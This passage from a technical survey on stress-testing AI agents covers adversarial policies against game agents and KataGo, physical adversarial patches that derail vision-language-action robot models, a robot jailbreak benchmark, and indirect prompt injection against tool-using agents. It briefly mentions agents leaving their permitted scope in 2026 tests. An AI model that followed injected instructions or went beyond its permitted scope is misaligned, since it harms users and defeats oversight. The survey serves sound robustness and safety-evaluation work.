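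Anyone making the claim also has to specify what an outsider can still obtain. A limit on queries would hinder an attacker who needs 17 queries before every plan, or 800,000 in advance, but would not affect one who learns from recordings. Withholding recordings of the agent may not help either if recordings of another safe agent for the same task are public.

A robustness claim is safer if it assumes an attacker who knows the weights. Such an attacker can apply any perturbation that an outsider can within the same budget, so a limit that holds against every white-box attacker also holds against outsiders, and still holds if the weights leak. A failed white-box attack does not establish such a limit, so black-box attacks are worth running even when the tester has the weights.

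All the attacks in this group also require the ability to replace the agent's observations. Protecting the data between the sensor and the policy can therefore stop them, however much the attacker knows about the agent. This protection does not stop an attacker who changes the scene in front of the sensor.

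## Attacks through the surroundings and other agents

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies* that an attacker can change what an agent observes by acting in the same environment. Developers may object that nobody will ever replace an agent's observations, since few outsiders can, but this kind of attack doesn't require that access. Pedestrians change the camera image of a self-driving car by moving, and traders change the market data that a trading program receives by placing orders. They can't make a building disappear from the image, but an attack may not need that much control. The sensors stay accurate in these attacks, and the attacker influences the situation they measure.

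### An opponent trained against a fixed agent

Gleave and colleagues consider a game between the agent, whose policy $\pi$ stays fixed, and an opponent that the attacker controls. As in SA-RL, the attacker can treat the agent as part of the environment. If the agent takes action $a$ and the opponent takes action $b$, the next state has the probability

$$\hat{P}(s'\mid s,b) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

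The opponent's move $b$ replaces SA-RL's false observation. The attacker trains the opponent, called an adversarial policy, through many practice games and doesn't need the agent's weights. The attack assumes that the agent is fixed, which is reasonable because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it.

The experiments used four games between simulated robots. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. In Kick and Defend, one robot takes a penalty kick and the other keeps goal. In Sumo Humans, two humanoid robots each try to stay standing longer than the other, and Sumo Ants is the same game with four-legged robots. Another team had trained the agents under attack by self-play, against earlier versions of their opponents, for at least 680 million steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, less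 than 3% as many, and received a reward only at the end of a game.

The adversarial blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, yet the runner fell over without any contact. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker by replacing its position in the runner's observations with a typical starting position.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins when the runner can't see the blocker |
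|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

Hiding the adversarial blocker from the runner restored the runner's play almost completely, while hiding a normal blocker made it worse, so the attack must have worked through what the runner observed and not through physical force. Unusual behavior alone wasn't enough, since blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of their games.

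The attack was weaker in sumo, where an opponent that falls loses immediately. The attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring, which won 88% of games against one humanoid agent but only 62% and 45% against two others. Normal opponents did better against those two. Attacks on the four-legged robots mostly failed. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because a four-legged opponent's joints contribute only 15 values to the agent's observation, compared with 24 for a humanoid's. But four-legged robots are also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of values.

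Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker reduced the blocker's win rate to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new blocker against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first had. It did so by tripping the runner up.

### The attack on KataGo

The simulated robots were far from perfect at their games, so their weaknesses could have reflected a lack of skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this explanation on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo uses a neural network to propose moves and estimate the chance of winning, and a search to examine possible continuations. The number of visits measures how much it searches before each move. With 4,096 visits, it plays much better than the best humans.

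The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. It trained against fixed versions of KataGo, starting with older, weaker ones and moving to stronger ones as it improved, and learned only from its own moves. The attacker's search predicted KataGo's replies using KataGo's network without KataGo's own search, because simulating that search fully would have multiplied the compute by the number of visits.

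The first attack exploited a scoring rule. KataGo passed as if its territory were secure, but the attacker's stones were still inside it, so under the computer rules the territory earned no points. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game. The attacker was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues blocked this attack by preventing KataGo from passing too early, and the same attacker then lost all 1,000 test games.

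They then trained a second attacker against the patched program. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. This attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. Against the original KataGo, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits. Searching 10 million visits takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so it isn't a practical defence.

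Wang and colleagues estimate that the second attack used 14% as much compute as KataGo's training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put the figure at 10% because they estimate that KataGo's training used more compute.

Amateurs easily beat the attacker that defeated KataGo, so its wins point to a weakness in KataGo rather than to general skill at Go. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online without computer help. The trained attacker won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two Go programs it had never practised against, but people later used the strategy successfully against both. Hiding a Go program's weights therefore gives little protection if a similar program is public.

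### Three defences for Go programs

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games, initially 0.08%, from positions with such rings. The trained network won all 50 test games against the original attacker with just 32 visits per move. Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others, training new attackers against each. The last column of the table gives the attacker's training compute as a share of the defended program's.

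| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Ring positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
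| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Training on ring positions stopped the known attack but not its variants. The gift attack exploits a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The compute figures include training any earlier attacker the new one started from. With that earlier attacker already trained, developing the larger-ring attack took only about 293 more GPU-days, or 0.7% of the defended program's training compute.

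The second defence alternated between training the attacker and retraining KataGo. The final program beat almost all the attackers from earlier rounds but often lost to new ones. More search did not solve the problem. The separately trained attacker's win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096, but the attacker from the last round still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. The defence also reduced ordinary playing strength, since the original KataGo won 66% of its games against the defended program at 4,096 visits.

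The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The ring attack still worked, so convolutional networks are not the only cause. The researchers suspect self-play, in which a program may never meet an opponent that tests this weakness. The compute figure of 467% looks high because the transformer program took little compute to train. Adapting the original attacker took about 409 GPU-days, 73% of the compute used to train the program.

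In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) try to make adversarial policies easier to train. They use one language model to write possible reward functions for the attacker and another to compare the results of short training runs. In sumo, for example, the reward can include a bonus for destabilising the other robot. They also identify the states in which replacing the agent's action with a random one does the most harm, and reward the attacker for exploiting those states. They report higher success rates than earlier methods. The attacker can't change the agent's observations but does need to read them, which may be unrealistic for an outsider.

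### Lost games and safety constraints

KataGo's losses weaken one argument developers might make for an agent's safety, that excellent average performance and years of public use make serious hidden failures unlikely. People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case in which anyone had exploited these weaknesses. KataGo made only legal moves, so its losses refute a safety claim only if the claim counts losing as unsafe.

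The robot games are closer to safety tests, because a real robot could injure someone or damage itself by falling. But the win rate in You Shall Not Pass doesn't separate falls from other failures to reach the line. A tester interested in falls would reward the opponent for causing them, or for safety cost in general, rather than for winning.

That change creates another difficulty, because some opponents can cause a violation whatever the agent does. For example, a car can ram a stationary car from behind. A perturbation budget on observations doesn't limit this kind of attack, so the claim has to include direct limits on the other agent's behaviour, perhaps a top speed, a maximum braking rate and a minimum gap when changing lanes.

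Tseng and colleagues offer a criterion for deciding whether the agent is at fault. They call a system human-robust if an ordinarily skilled person, taking over at any point without hindsight, would not consistently achieve a substantially better outcome. None of the Go programs met this criterion, since an amateur could avoid the ring attack by capturing the attacker's small group inside the ring in time. In a driving simulator, a tester could restore the state a few seconds before a collision and let a human driver or a reference controller take over. If the replacement driver also crashes every time, the scenario reveals little about the agent.

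### Moving the surroundings along the critic's gradient

An attacker can also change the environment directly, without training an opponent. Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, do this in a simulator using the agent's critic $V$. For an observation $x$, they compute the change

$$\eta = -\epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x V(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x V(x)\rVert}$$

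and then modify the simulated world so that its true observation becomes approximately $x + \eta$. In their driving task, this means changing the positions and speeds of nearby cars. Suppose the critic's gradient is 0.3 for the gap to the car ahead and 0.4 for that car's speed, with no effect from other inputs. The gradient's length is 0.5, so a budget of 0.05 gives changes of $-0.03$ and $-0.04$. If one unit stands for 100 metres of gap or 20 metres per second of speed, the attack moves the car ahead 3 metres closer and makes it 0.8 metres per second slower.

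This avoids the flaw of the usual critic attack on observations, because the agent really is in the bad state. Results from Schott and colleagues are consistent with this reasoning. Following the critic's gradient did more damage than making the agent's preferred action less likely when they changed the environment, but less damage when they changed only the observations.

Trained adversaries reduced performance more than the critic attack at large budgets, probably because they could plan ahead, but less at small ones. Schott and colleagues developed the attack mainly to train more robust agents and measured its effect on performance, so a safety test would need to use a safety critic and count collisions.

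The altered state may also be one that the simulator's normal dynamics could never produce. If a car suddenly appears directly in front of the agent, a collision may be unavoidable. One remedy is to search over the other car's commands instead of its position. For example, suppose it drives 30 metres ahead of the agent, both at 20 metres per second, and then brakes at a constant rate $b$. If the agent doesn't react, the gap after $t$ seconds is

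$$30 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,t^2$$

until the other car stops. After 3 seconds, each additional 1 metre per second squared of braking has shortened the gap by 4.5 metres, and a rate of about 6.7 closes it completely. A simulator that supports gradients can compute such slopes for every steering and braking command in a scenario. The attacker then adjusts the commands to reduce the smallest gap between the cars, within limits on what a real car can do. If the simulator can also differentiate through the agent's policy, the slopes include the agent's own reaction. As with PGD, the tester should start the search from several different points.

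### Altering the chosen action

An action attack leaves the observation accurate and adds a change $\delta$ to the policy's command. It can represent an intruder on the link to the motors, worn parts, or the difference between simulated and real motors. Making the policy less sensitive to its observations offers no direct protection, because the change is added after the policy has chosen a command. A safety filter on the commands can help only if it acts after the attack, so a safety claim has to specify where the change enters.

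Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, train a critic that expects the attack to continue. It satisfies

$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')}\,Q_{\text{adv}}(s',a'+\delta)\Big].$$

The minimum inside the equation makes the estimate account for later attacks, which an ordinary critic leaves out. The table gives average rewards for PPO agents without special training. "Largest random" attacks change every motor command by the full budget, up or down at random.

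| Robot | No attack | Random | Largest random | Ordinary critic | Attack-aware critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,964 | 2,429 | 1,876 | 540 | −114 |
| Walker2d | 4,324 | 4,283 | 3,992 | 2,511 | 1,319 |
| Hopper | 3,180 | 2,916 | 2,713 | 1,551 | 1,473 |

On Walker2d, random motor errors lowered the reward by about 1%, while attacks using the attack-aware critic lowered it by about 70%. Testing with random errors alone would therefore have missed almost all of the weakness. On Hopper, attacks using either critic lowered the reward by similar amounts, so planning for later attacks added little.

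### Searching for rare failures

An agent can also fail in situations that arise without an attacker but are so rare that ordinary testing misses them. If an agent completes $n$ random episodes without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that its failure probability is below about $3/n$. Showing that an agent fails at most once in 10,000 episodes would therefore take about 30,000 episodes without a failure.

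Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, search for such failures among the situations the agent would normally encounter. They train a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions. The finished agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learns from records of weaker versions of the agent from earlier in training. For each test, they draw many random starting conditions and run the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk.

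They tested the method on a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a humanoid robot, which failed if it fell. The table gives medians over five agents for each task.

| Task | Episodes to find a failure, random testing | Episodes, guided search | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

The humanoid's training took about 300,000 episodes, and a random test of that length would still have had a 6.5% chance of finding no failure in the median agent. The guided search took about 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours for random testing. However, the guided search relies on the finished agent failing in similar ways to its earlier versions. A simpler method, which repeated the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, found no failures in one humanoid agent.

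A failure after 33 guided episodes doesn't mean that the agent fails in 3% of ordinary ones. To estimate the true rate, Uesato and colleagues choose tests at random from a distribution $q$ that favours risky starting conditions, and weight each result by how likely its starting conditions are in normal use:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,C_i,$$

where $p$ is the normal distribution of starting conditions and $C_i$ is 1 if test $i$ ends in failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose 1% of normal episodes start on an icy road, the agent crashes in 2% of those, and it never crashes otherwise. A tester who makes half of 1,000 episodes icy can expect 10 crashes, a raw rate of 1%. Each crash has a weight of $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$, so the estimate is $10 \times 0.02/1{,}000 = 0.0002$, the correct rate.

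With this weighting, Uesato and colleagues needed 750 driving episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, while random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, the weighted method needed 15,000 episodes and random testing needed 510,000. The estimate can still be too low if the predictor wrongly rates a dangerous situation as safe, because the test may then never include it. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

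Adaptive stress testing similarly accounts for likelihood, but for events during an episode. It trains an attacker to choose a disturbance at each step, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's movement. The attacker receives a large reward for causing a failure, plus the logarithm of each disturbance's probability, so unlikely disturbances reduce the total reward. If one failure requires a single event with probability 1 in a million, and another requires three independent events with probability 0.05 each, the attacker should prefer the second, which is 125 times as likely. Without this penalty, the search may return collisions that would almost never occur in real traffic.

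The likelihood of a failure matters most when testing a claim about how often failures happen. One valid counterexample, however rare, refutes a claim that the agent never fails in any permitted situation. In both cases, readers of the test report need the likelihood, and the traffic or weather model used to calculate it, to judge how urgent the failure is. The most likely failure is only one of many, so its probability can be far below the agent's overall failure rate.

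## Robots controlled by vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action (VLA) models take a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the bread in the basket", and output motor commands. To attack a robot controlled by one, an attacker may need only a printed picture placed in the camera's view, and researchers have tested this kind of attack. Most VLA models learn from demonstrations, as cloned policies do, so a tester usually has no safety critic to guide the attack.

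### From camera image to motor command

OpenVLA, an open-source model with about 7 billion parameters, is the most common target. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, divide it into four parts:

1. The vision encoder $f_{\text{v}}$ turns the image $x$ into a list of vectors that describe its contents.
2. The projector $f_{\text{prj}}$ converts these vectors into visual tokens, the format in which the language model receives words.
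3. The language model $f_{\text{llm}}$ combines the visual tokens with the tokens of the instruction $c$.
4. The action head $f_{\text{act}}$ turns the result into a command $y$, typically seven numbers for the gripper's movement, its rotation and whether it opens or closes.

Written as one formula, this is

$$y = f_{\text{act}}\Big(f_{\text{llm}}\big(\big[f_{\text{prj}}(f_{\text{v}}(x)),\ \text{tok}(c)\big]\big)\Big).$$

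To see how a patch $\delta$ affects the command, a white-box attacker has to carry a gradient back through all four parts and through the step that pastes the patch into the image. Let $A$, $H$, $R$, $V$ and $P$ be the matrices of derivatives for the action head, language model, projector, vision encoder and pasting step. The gradient of a loss $L$ is then

$$\nabla_\delta L = P^{\top} V^{\top} R^{\top} H^{\top} A^{\top}\, \nabla_y L .$$

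If any factor is zero, the whole gradient is zero, and this usually happens at the action head. OpenVLA picks each number in the command from a fixed list of action tokens, so the attacker has to differentiate the token probabilities rather than the chosen token, as with DQN agents. If the tokens for movements of $-1$, 0 and 1 cm have probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the average movement is 0.2 cm, and this average varies smoothly with the image.

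An attacker can also design a patch without using the action head. Lu and colleagues mainly push the projector's output away from its value for the clean image, and use the language model to draw attention towards the patch. Their loss does not include an action, which helps the patch work on models with other action heads but means the attacker can't aim it at a particular movement.

### One pattern for many views

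Most observation attacks change every pixel a little. A patch changes a small area as much as the attacker likes, so the budget limits its area. Lu and colleagues use a square of 50 by 50 pixels in an image of 224 by 224, about 5% of the total. If $T$ describes where and at what angle the patch appears, $\mathcal{R}(\delta;T)$ is the patch as the camera would record it, and the mask $M_T$ is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, the altered image is

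$$\tilde{x} = (1-M_T)\odot x + M_T\odot \mathcal{R}(\delta;T),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. An untargeted attacker pushes the action away from the one the policy $\pi$ chooses for the clean image. A targeted attacker pulls it towards a chosen action $a^\dagger$. In their simplest forms, the two objectives are

$$\max_\delta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,c,T}\,\big\lVert \pi(\tilde{x},c)-\pi(x,c)\big\rVert^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_\delta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,c,T}\,\big\lVert \pi(\tilde{x},c)-a^\dagger\big\rVert^2 .$$

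The attacker has to average over images, instructions and placements because they can't reprint the patch at every step. Suppose one pattern shifts the gripper by 10 mm when the patch is in one exact position but has no effect in nine neighbouring positions, while another shifts it by 4 mm in all ten. An attacker who optimises only for the first position would choose the first pattern. But its average effect is only 1 mm, compared with 4 mm for the second, and a slight change in the camera's angle would probably defeat it.

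The attacker computes the gradient on a small random batch of images and patch placements, updates the patch, and repeats with a new batch. The search resembles projected gradient descent, but each pixel only has to stay within the range of valid colours. The attacker optimises the patch only for the variation they simulate. Lu and colleagues vary its position, skew and rotation but keep its area constant, so they don't simulate its change in apparent size as a camera moves closer. Lighting and printing errors also introduce variation.

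### What the attacker needs to know

Lu and colleagues trained their patch on OpenVLA and then applied it to other models without using those models' weights. They justify this with a bound. If the target's image features are a linear function of the surrogate's, apart from an error that can change by at most $\varepsilon_E$, then

$$\lVert \Delta g\rVert_2 \ \ge\ \sigma_{\min}\,\lVert \Delta z\rVert_2 - \varepsilon_E ,$$

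where $\Delta z$ and $\Delta g$ are the changes that the patch causes in the surrogate's and the target's features, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest factor by which the linear map can stretch a vector. The bound is useless if $\sigma_{\min}$ is close to zero. Lu and colleagues found that a linear map explained about 65% of the variation in a target's features, but this doesn't determine $\sigma_{\min}$. Even a large change in features need not change the action.

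The attacker in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) can use the target model's internals but sees only the first 10 to 40 frames of a run. The attack places the patch where the model's attention to the instruction is strongest. It then optimises the patch's pattern to move attention away from the objects named in the instruction and make the arm's path bend sharply. Computing a patch took about 50 seconds on a high-end graphics processor. Unless the robot repeats the same task, a real attacker would have to print and place the patch before the run ended.

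*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) hides the attack in a patch that looks like a natural picture. The method, DURA, uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many steps. DURA adds some noise to an ordinary picture, then removes it step by step, adjusting the picture after each step to bring the robot's action closer to the attacker's target. An attacker who has the model's weights can use a gradient to choose the direction of each adjustment. Without the weights, the attacker submits 2,048 random variants at each of 100 updates and moves the picture towards the variants that worked best, which takes 204,800 queries for one patch. On six automatic image measures, the DURA patch is closer to an undisturbed scene than older patches are, but these measures don't show whether a person in the room would notice it.

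*When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents the test suite VLA-Fool. The suite includes white-box patches that imitate a small object in the scene or sit on the robot's arm, as well as image noise, altered instructions, and joint attacks that break the match between image and text.

### Results in simulation

All four studies used LIBERO, whose simulated tasks come in four groups of ten. The table gives the share of failed runs, averaged over the groups. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned with a different method. Hume, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_0$-FAST are other VLA models.

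| Attack | Access to the target | Target | Failures, no attack | Failures, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferable patch | None (trained on OpenVLA) | OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all tasks | 2% | 94% |
| Transferable patch | None (trained on OpenVLA) | OpenVLA-OFT, one model per group | 3% | 57% |
| Transferable patch | None (trained on OpenVLA) | $\pi_0$ | 8% | 14% |
| Patch from the first 30 frames | Internals, early frames only | OpenVLA | Not listed | 81% |
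| Patch from the first 30 frames | Internals, early frames only | Hume | Not listed | 84% |
| VLA-Fool, object patch | Weights | OpenVLA | Not listed | 75% |
| VLA-Fool, arm patch | Weights | OpenVLA | Not listed | 100% |
| DURA | Weights | OpenVLA | 24% | 100% |
| DURA | Actions only | OpenVLA | 24% | 86% |
| DURA | Actions only | $\pi_0$-FAST | 15% | 100% |

A robot can fail without any attack, and even a harmless picture can distract it or cover something it needs to see. Han and colleagues tested this with an unaltered version of their picture, which raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5% and that of $\pi_0$-FAST from 14.5% to 20.8%. An older patch method that they adapted for black-box use raised OpenVLA's failure rate to 42.3%, only 2.8 percentage points higher than with the harmless picture.

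The same control casts doubt on the transfer to $\pi_0$. The transferable patch raised that model's failure rate by 6 percentage points, about as much as the harmless picture did on the related $\pi_0$-FAST. When Han and colleagues tested the transferable patch on $\pi_0$-FAST, the failure rate was 26.0%, only about 5 points higher than with the harmless picture. The patch clearly transfers between versions of OpenVLA, but there is little evidence that it transfers to a different family of models.

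Lu and colleagues also removed parts of their attack one at a time and measured the success rate of one set of targets. Under the full attack, the rate was 61.5%. Removing the loss that changes the image features weakened the attack most, raising the rate to 85.75%. Removing any of the other three components (the attention loss, the loss that confuses the patch's meaning, or the added noise that makes training harder) left the rate between 62.25% and 63.5%. With 400 runs per condition, differences of 1 or 2 points could easily be due to chance. Patch size had a much clearer effect, with success falling from 79.75% for a patch covering 3% of the image to 20.75% for one covering 10%.

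The VLA-Fool figures need the most caution. Yan and colleagues ended each run after 200 steps, whereas Wang and colleagues allowed between 220 and 520, depending on the task group. A robot still making progress at step 200 would count as a failure, and this would happen most often in the long tasks. Random salt-and-pepper noise over the whole image caused 85% of runs to fail, more than the optimised object patch did. The number of runs is also unclear, because five trials on each of ten tasks can't produce a figure such as 73.81%.

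Altered instructions caused failure rates of about 40% to 82%, but some of the changes replaced a colour or size word. A robot that correctly follows the new instruction and picks up a different object fails the original task. Such a failure is evidence of a problem with controlling who can write instructions rather than with the model's ability to follow them.

### Trials on physical arms

In the tables of Lu and colleagues and Han and colleagues, "physical" means that the patch was made on a version of OpenVLA trained on recordings of real robots. The results in those columns still come from the simulator. These patches usually did less damage than patches made on a version trained in simulation. For example, OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four groups, had a success rate of 40.25% under the transferable patch made on the real-robot version and 5.75% under the one made on the simulation version.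 Lu and colleagues suggest that smoother trajectories and mechanical redundancy help real robots resist the attack, but this can't explain the gap because the robots under attack were simulated in both cases. A mismatch between real training images and simulated test images is a more likely cause.

The strongest physical evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who mounted a printed patch 18 cm square in the workspace of a real arm. They ran each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. With the patch, successes fell from 36 to 6 in one task and from 29 to 4 in the other, differences too large to be due to chance. They did not test a harmless card of the same size as a control, but to explain drops of 60 and 50 percentage points, such a card would need a much larger effect than Han and colleagues' picture had in simulation.

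The setup favoured the attacker because the patch faced an overhead camera almost directly, so it did not have to work despite large changes in viewing angle. Fine image detail seems to matter less. In simulation, compressing the patched images reduced the average failure rate only from 81.0% to 79.2%, and blurring them reduced it only to 80.2%.

Han and colleagues tested whether a patch could switch a chosen behaviour on and off. When the printed patch appeared in view of a real arm putting a slice of bread into a basket, the arm moved to the target action and stayed still. It resumed the task when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. Since the instruction and the weights stayed the same, the patch must have caused the change. They don't give a success rate for this demonstration. Lu and colleagues report that their patch made a real robot fail in every attempt,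 but they tested only three tasks, three times each.

### Harmful commands and useful work

Patches alter what the robot sees. A user can also request something harmful through a jailbreak, which phrases or frames the request so that the model accepts what it would normally refuse. *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models that could serve as a robot's planner. Its 18 categories of harm come from industrial safety standards, Asimov's laws of robotics and accident reports. A language model proposed categories from the standards, and human experts revised them.

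Six categories concern contact or motion: collisions with people, collisions with other robots, collisions with objects, excessive force, unsafe motion, and trapping or crushing. Four concern the capture, misuse, sharing and storage of private data. The other eight are discrimination, deception, public disruption, pornography, hateful conduct, terrorism or weapons, theft, and trespassing.

The dataset pairs each image with a harmful goal and a benign one, both feasible in the scene. In a handover, for example, one goal requires excessive force and the other a gentle grip. A new set contains 90 generated images, five for each category. Another 500 images come from five existing collections of robot and driving images, 100 from each, and a vision-language model wrote their goals. The pairs help expose a defence that achieves security by refusing everything.

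For each attack, the attack success rate is the share of harmful goals that the model accepts. The security rate $S$ is 1 minus the average of these success rates, and the utility rate $U$ is the share of benign goals that the model accepts. Yeke and colleagues combine them in a harmonic mean,

$$\text{score} = \frac{2SU}{S+U}.$$

A model that refuses everything has $S = 1$ and $U = 0$, so it scores 0, although the ordinary mean would be 0.5. A model that accepts everything also scores 0.

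Without an attack, Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview refused 88.4% of the harmful goals and accepted 97.6% of the benign ones. Under the benchmark's four attacks, its security rate fell to an average of about 59% over all 590 images. Two defences, a safety prompt from Google and RoboGuard, which checks the robot's plan against rules, raised it to about 65%. Across all datasets and defences, the most effective attack succeeded in 74% of attempts and the second most effective in about 49%.

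The security rate is averaged over attacks, so it overstates how safe the robot is against the strongest one. On the 90 new images, the model with RoboGuard had a security rate of 65% and a utility rate of 100%, for a combined score of 78.8%. But the best single attack succeeded in 94.4% of cases. An attacker who knows this will use that attack, which lowers the security rate to 5.6% and the combined score to about 11%. Adding a few weak attacks to the benchmark would raise the official score without making the robot safer. To support a claim about the worst case, testers should count a harmful goal as blocked only if no attack achieves it.

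The model accepted every benign goal with RoboGuard, but only about 94% without a defence. A filter that can only refuse requests could not increase acceptance, so the two setups probably differed in some other way.

### From a failed task to an unsafe robot

The four patch studies mainly count failed tasks. Wang and colleagues also give an attack partial credit for delaying the robot. If a run normally takes 100 steps, takes 160 under attack and may last 220, the attack scores $60/(221-100) \approx 0.5$, even if the arm moves safely throughout. Han and colleagues also define attack precision, the share of steps on which the robot carries out the target action. They describe this precision as high, but their main tables give only failures. None of the four studies reports contact force, collisions or entry into forbidden zones as an outcome of its attacks. RoboJailBench has categories for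 force and collisions, but the model only answers "okay" or "deny" to a single still image. No robot moves, so the benchmark measures whether the model accepts a harmful goal, not whether the robot would carry it out.

A failed task, like a lost reward, need not involve any danger, and an arm that knocks over a glass on its way to the basket may still succeed. If $F$ is the share of runs that fail, and $v_F$ and $v_S$ are the shares of failed and successful runs that contain a safety violation, the overall share with a violation is

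$$F\,v_F + (1-F)\,v_S .$$

In the first physical task of Wang and colleagues, the attack raised the failure rate $F$ from 0.28 to 0.88. If 5% of both failed and successful runs contain a violation, the violation rate stays at 5%. If half of the failed runs and 5% of the successful ones contain a violation, the rate rises from 18% to 45%. Both assumptions fit the published success rates, so those rates don't establish whether the robot became less safe.

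To find out whether an adversarial patch pushes a robot out of its safe region, a tester has to record contact forces and positions at every step, with and without the patch, while leaving the controller's speed and force limits on. A simulator can log these values easily, but a physical arm needs force or torque measurements and a reliable record of its position.

A fixed target such as "move forward" is dangerous only when something is in front of the arm. Since the patch also stays fixed during a run, a safety tester would ideally search for the patch with the highest average safety cost over whole runs. DURA's query method could do this in principle, because it needs only one number for each candidate, but each query would be a full run, and 204,800 one-minute runs would take 142 days on a single simulator. A faster approach is to generate a few dozen patches with ordinary gradient attacks,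 measure the safety cost of each, and retest the highest-cost patch on new runs.

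## Software agents that act on text

A tool-using language-model agent reads text, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats this until it has finished the user's task. Its tools might search an inbox, add a calendar appointment or make a bank transfer. The agent's observation is all the text it has received so far, and its action is the next tool call or reply. The agent receives both its instructions and its information about the world as text, so an attacker who can change what it reads may be able to give it instructions.

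### Writing the safe region

Designers can limit which tool calls the agent makes, which data leave the system, and what state the system ends in. A limit on tool calls has to cover their arguments as well as their names. For example, an email assistant needs to send email, but an attacker can use the same tool to steal data, so a useful rule restricts who can receive the email.

To test a limit on what data an agent may reveal, a tester can plant an invented secret and search the agent's output for it. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) do this in several tests in *Adaptive Adversaries*. Their main check for one password looks only for the exact text, so an agent that revealed only an encoded copy would pass, even though anyone could decode it.

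To check the end state, a program compares accounts, files and sent messages before and after the run. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test environment, uses such checks because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack a language model acting as judge. But some violations leave the end state unchanged. If an agent puts a password in the address of a web page it opens, the page's owner receives the password, but nothing in the user's inbox or bank account changes. A tester therefore also needs the record of tool calls, which *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses alongside the end state. These checks don't depend on why the agent broke the rule, which is useful because in some 2026 test incidents agents left their permitted scope with no attacker present.

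### Indirect prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in an email, web page, file or other material that the agent will read while working for someone else. The agent then follows the instruction as if it came from the user. In a direct injection, the person typing to the model tries to override the developer's instructions.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) explain why prompt injection works in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. The software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of tool calls into one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Special markers show where each part begins, but the model processes all the parts the same way.

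An agent can't ignore every instruction in the material it reads. One of AgentDojo's tasks is to pay a bill stored in a file, so the agent has to take the amount and the recipient from that file. A robot arm that receives its goal as an input has the same difficulty.

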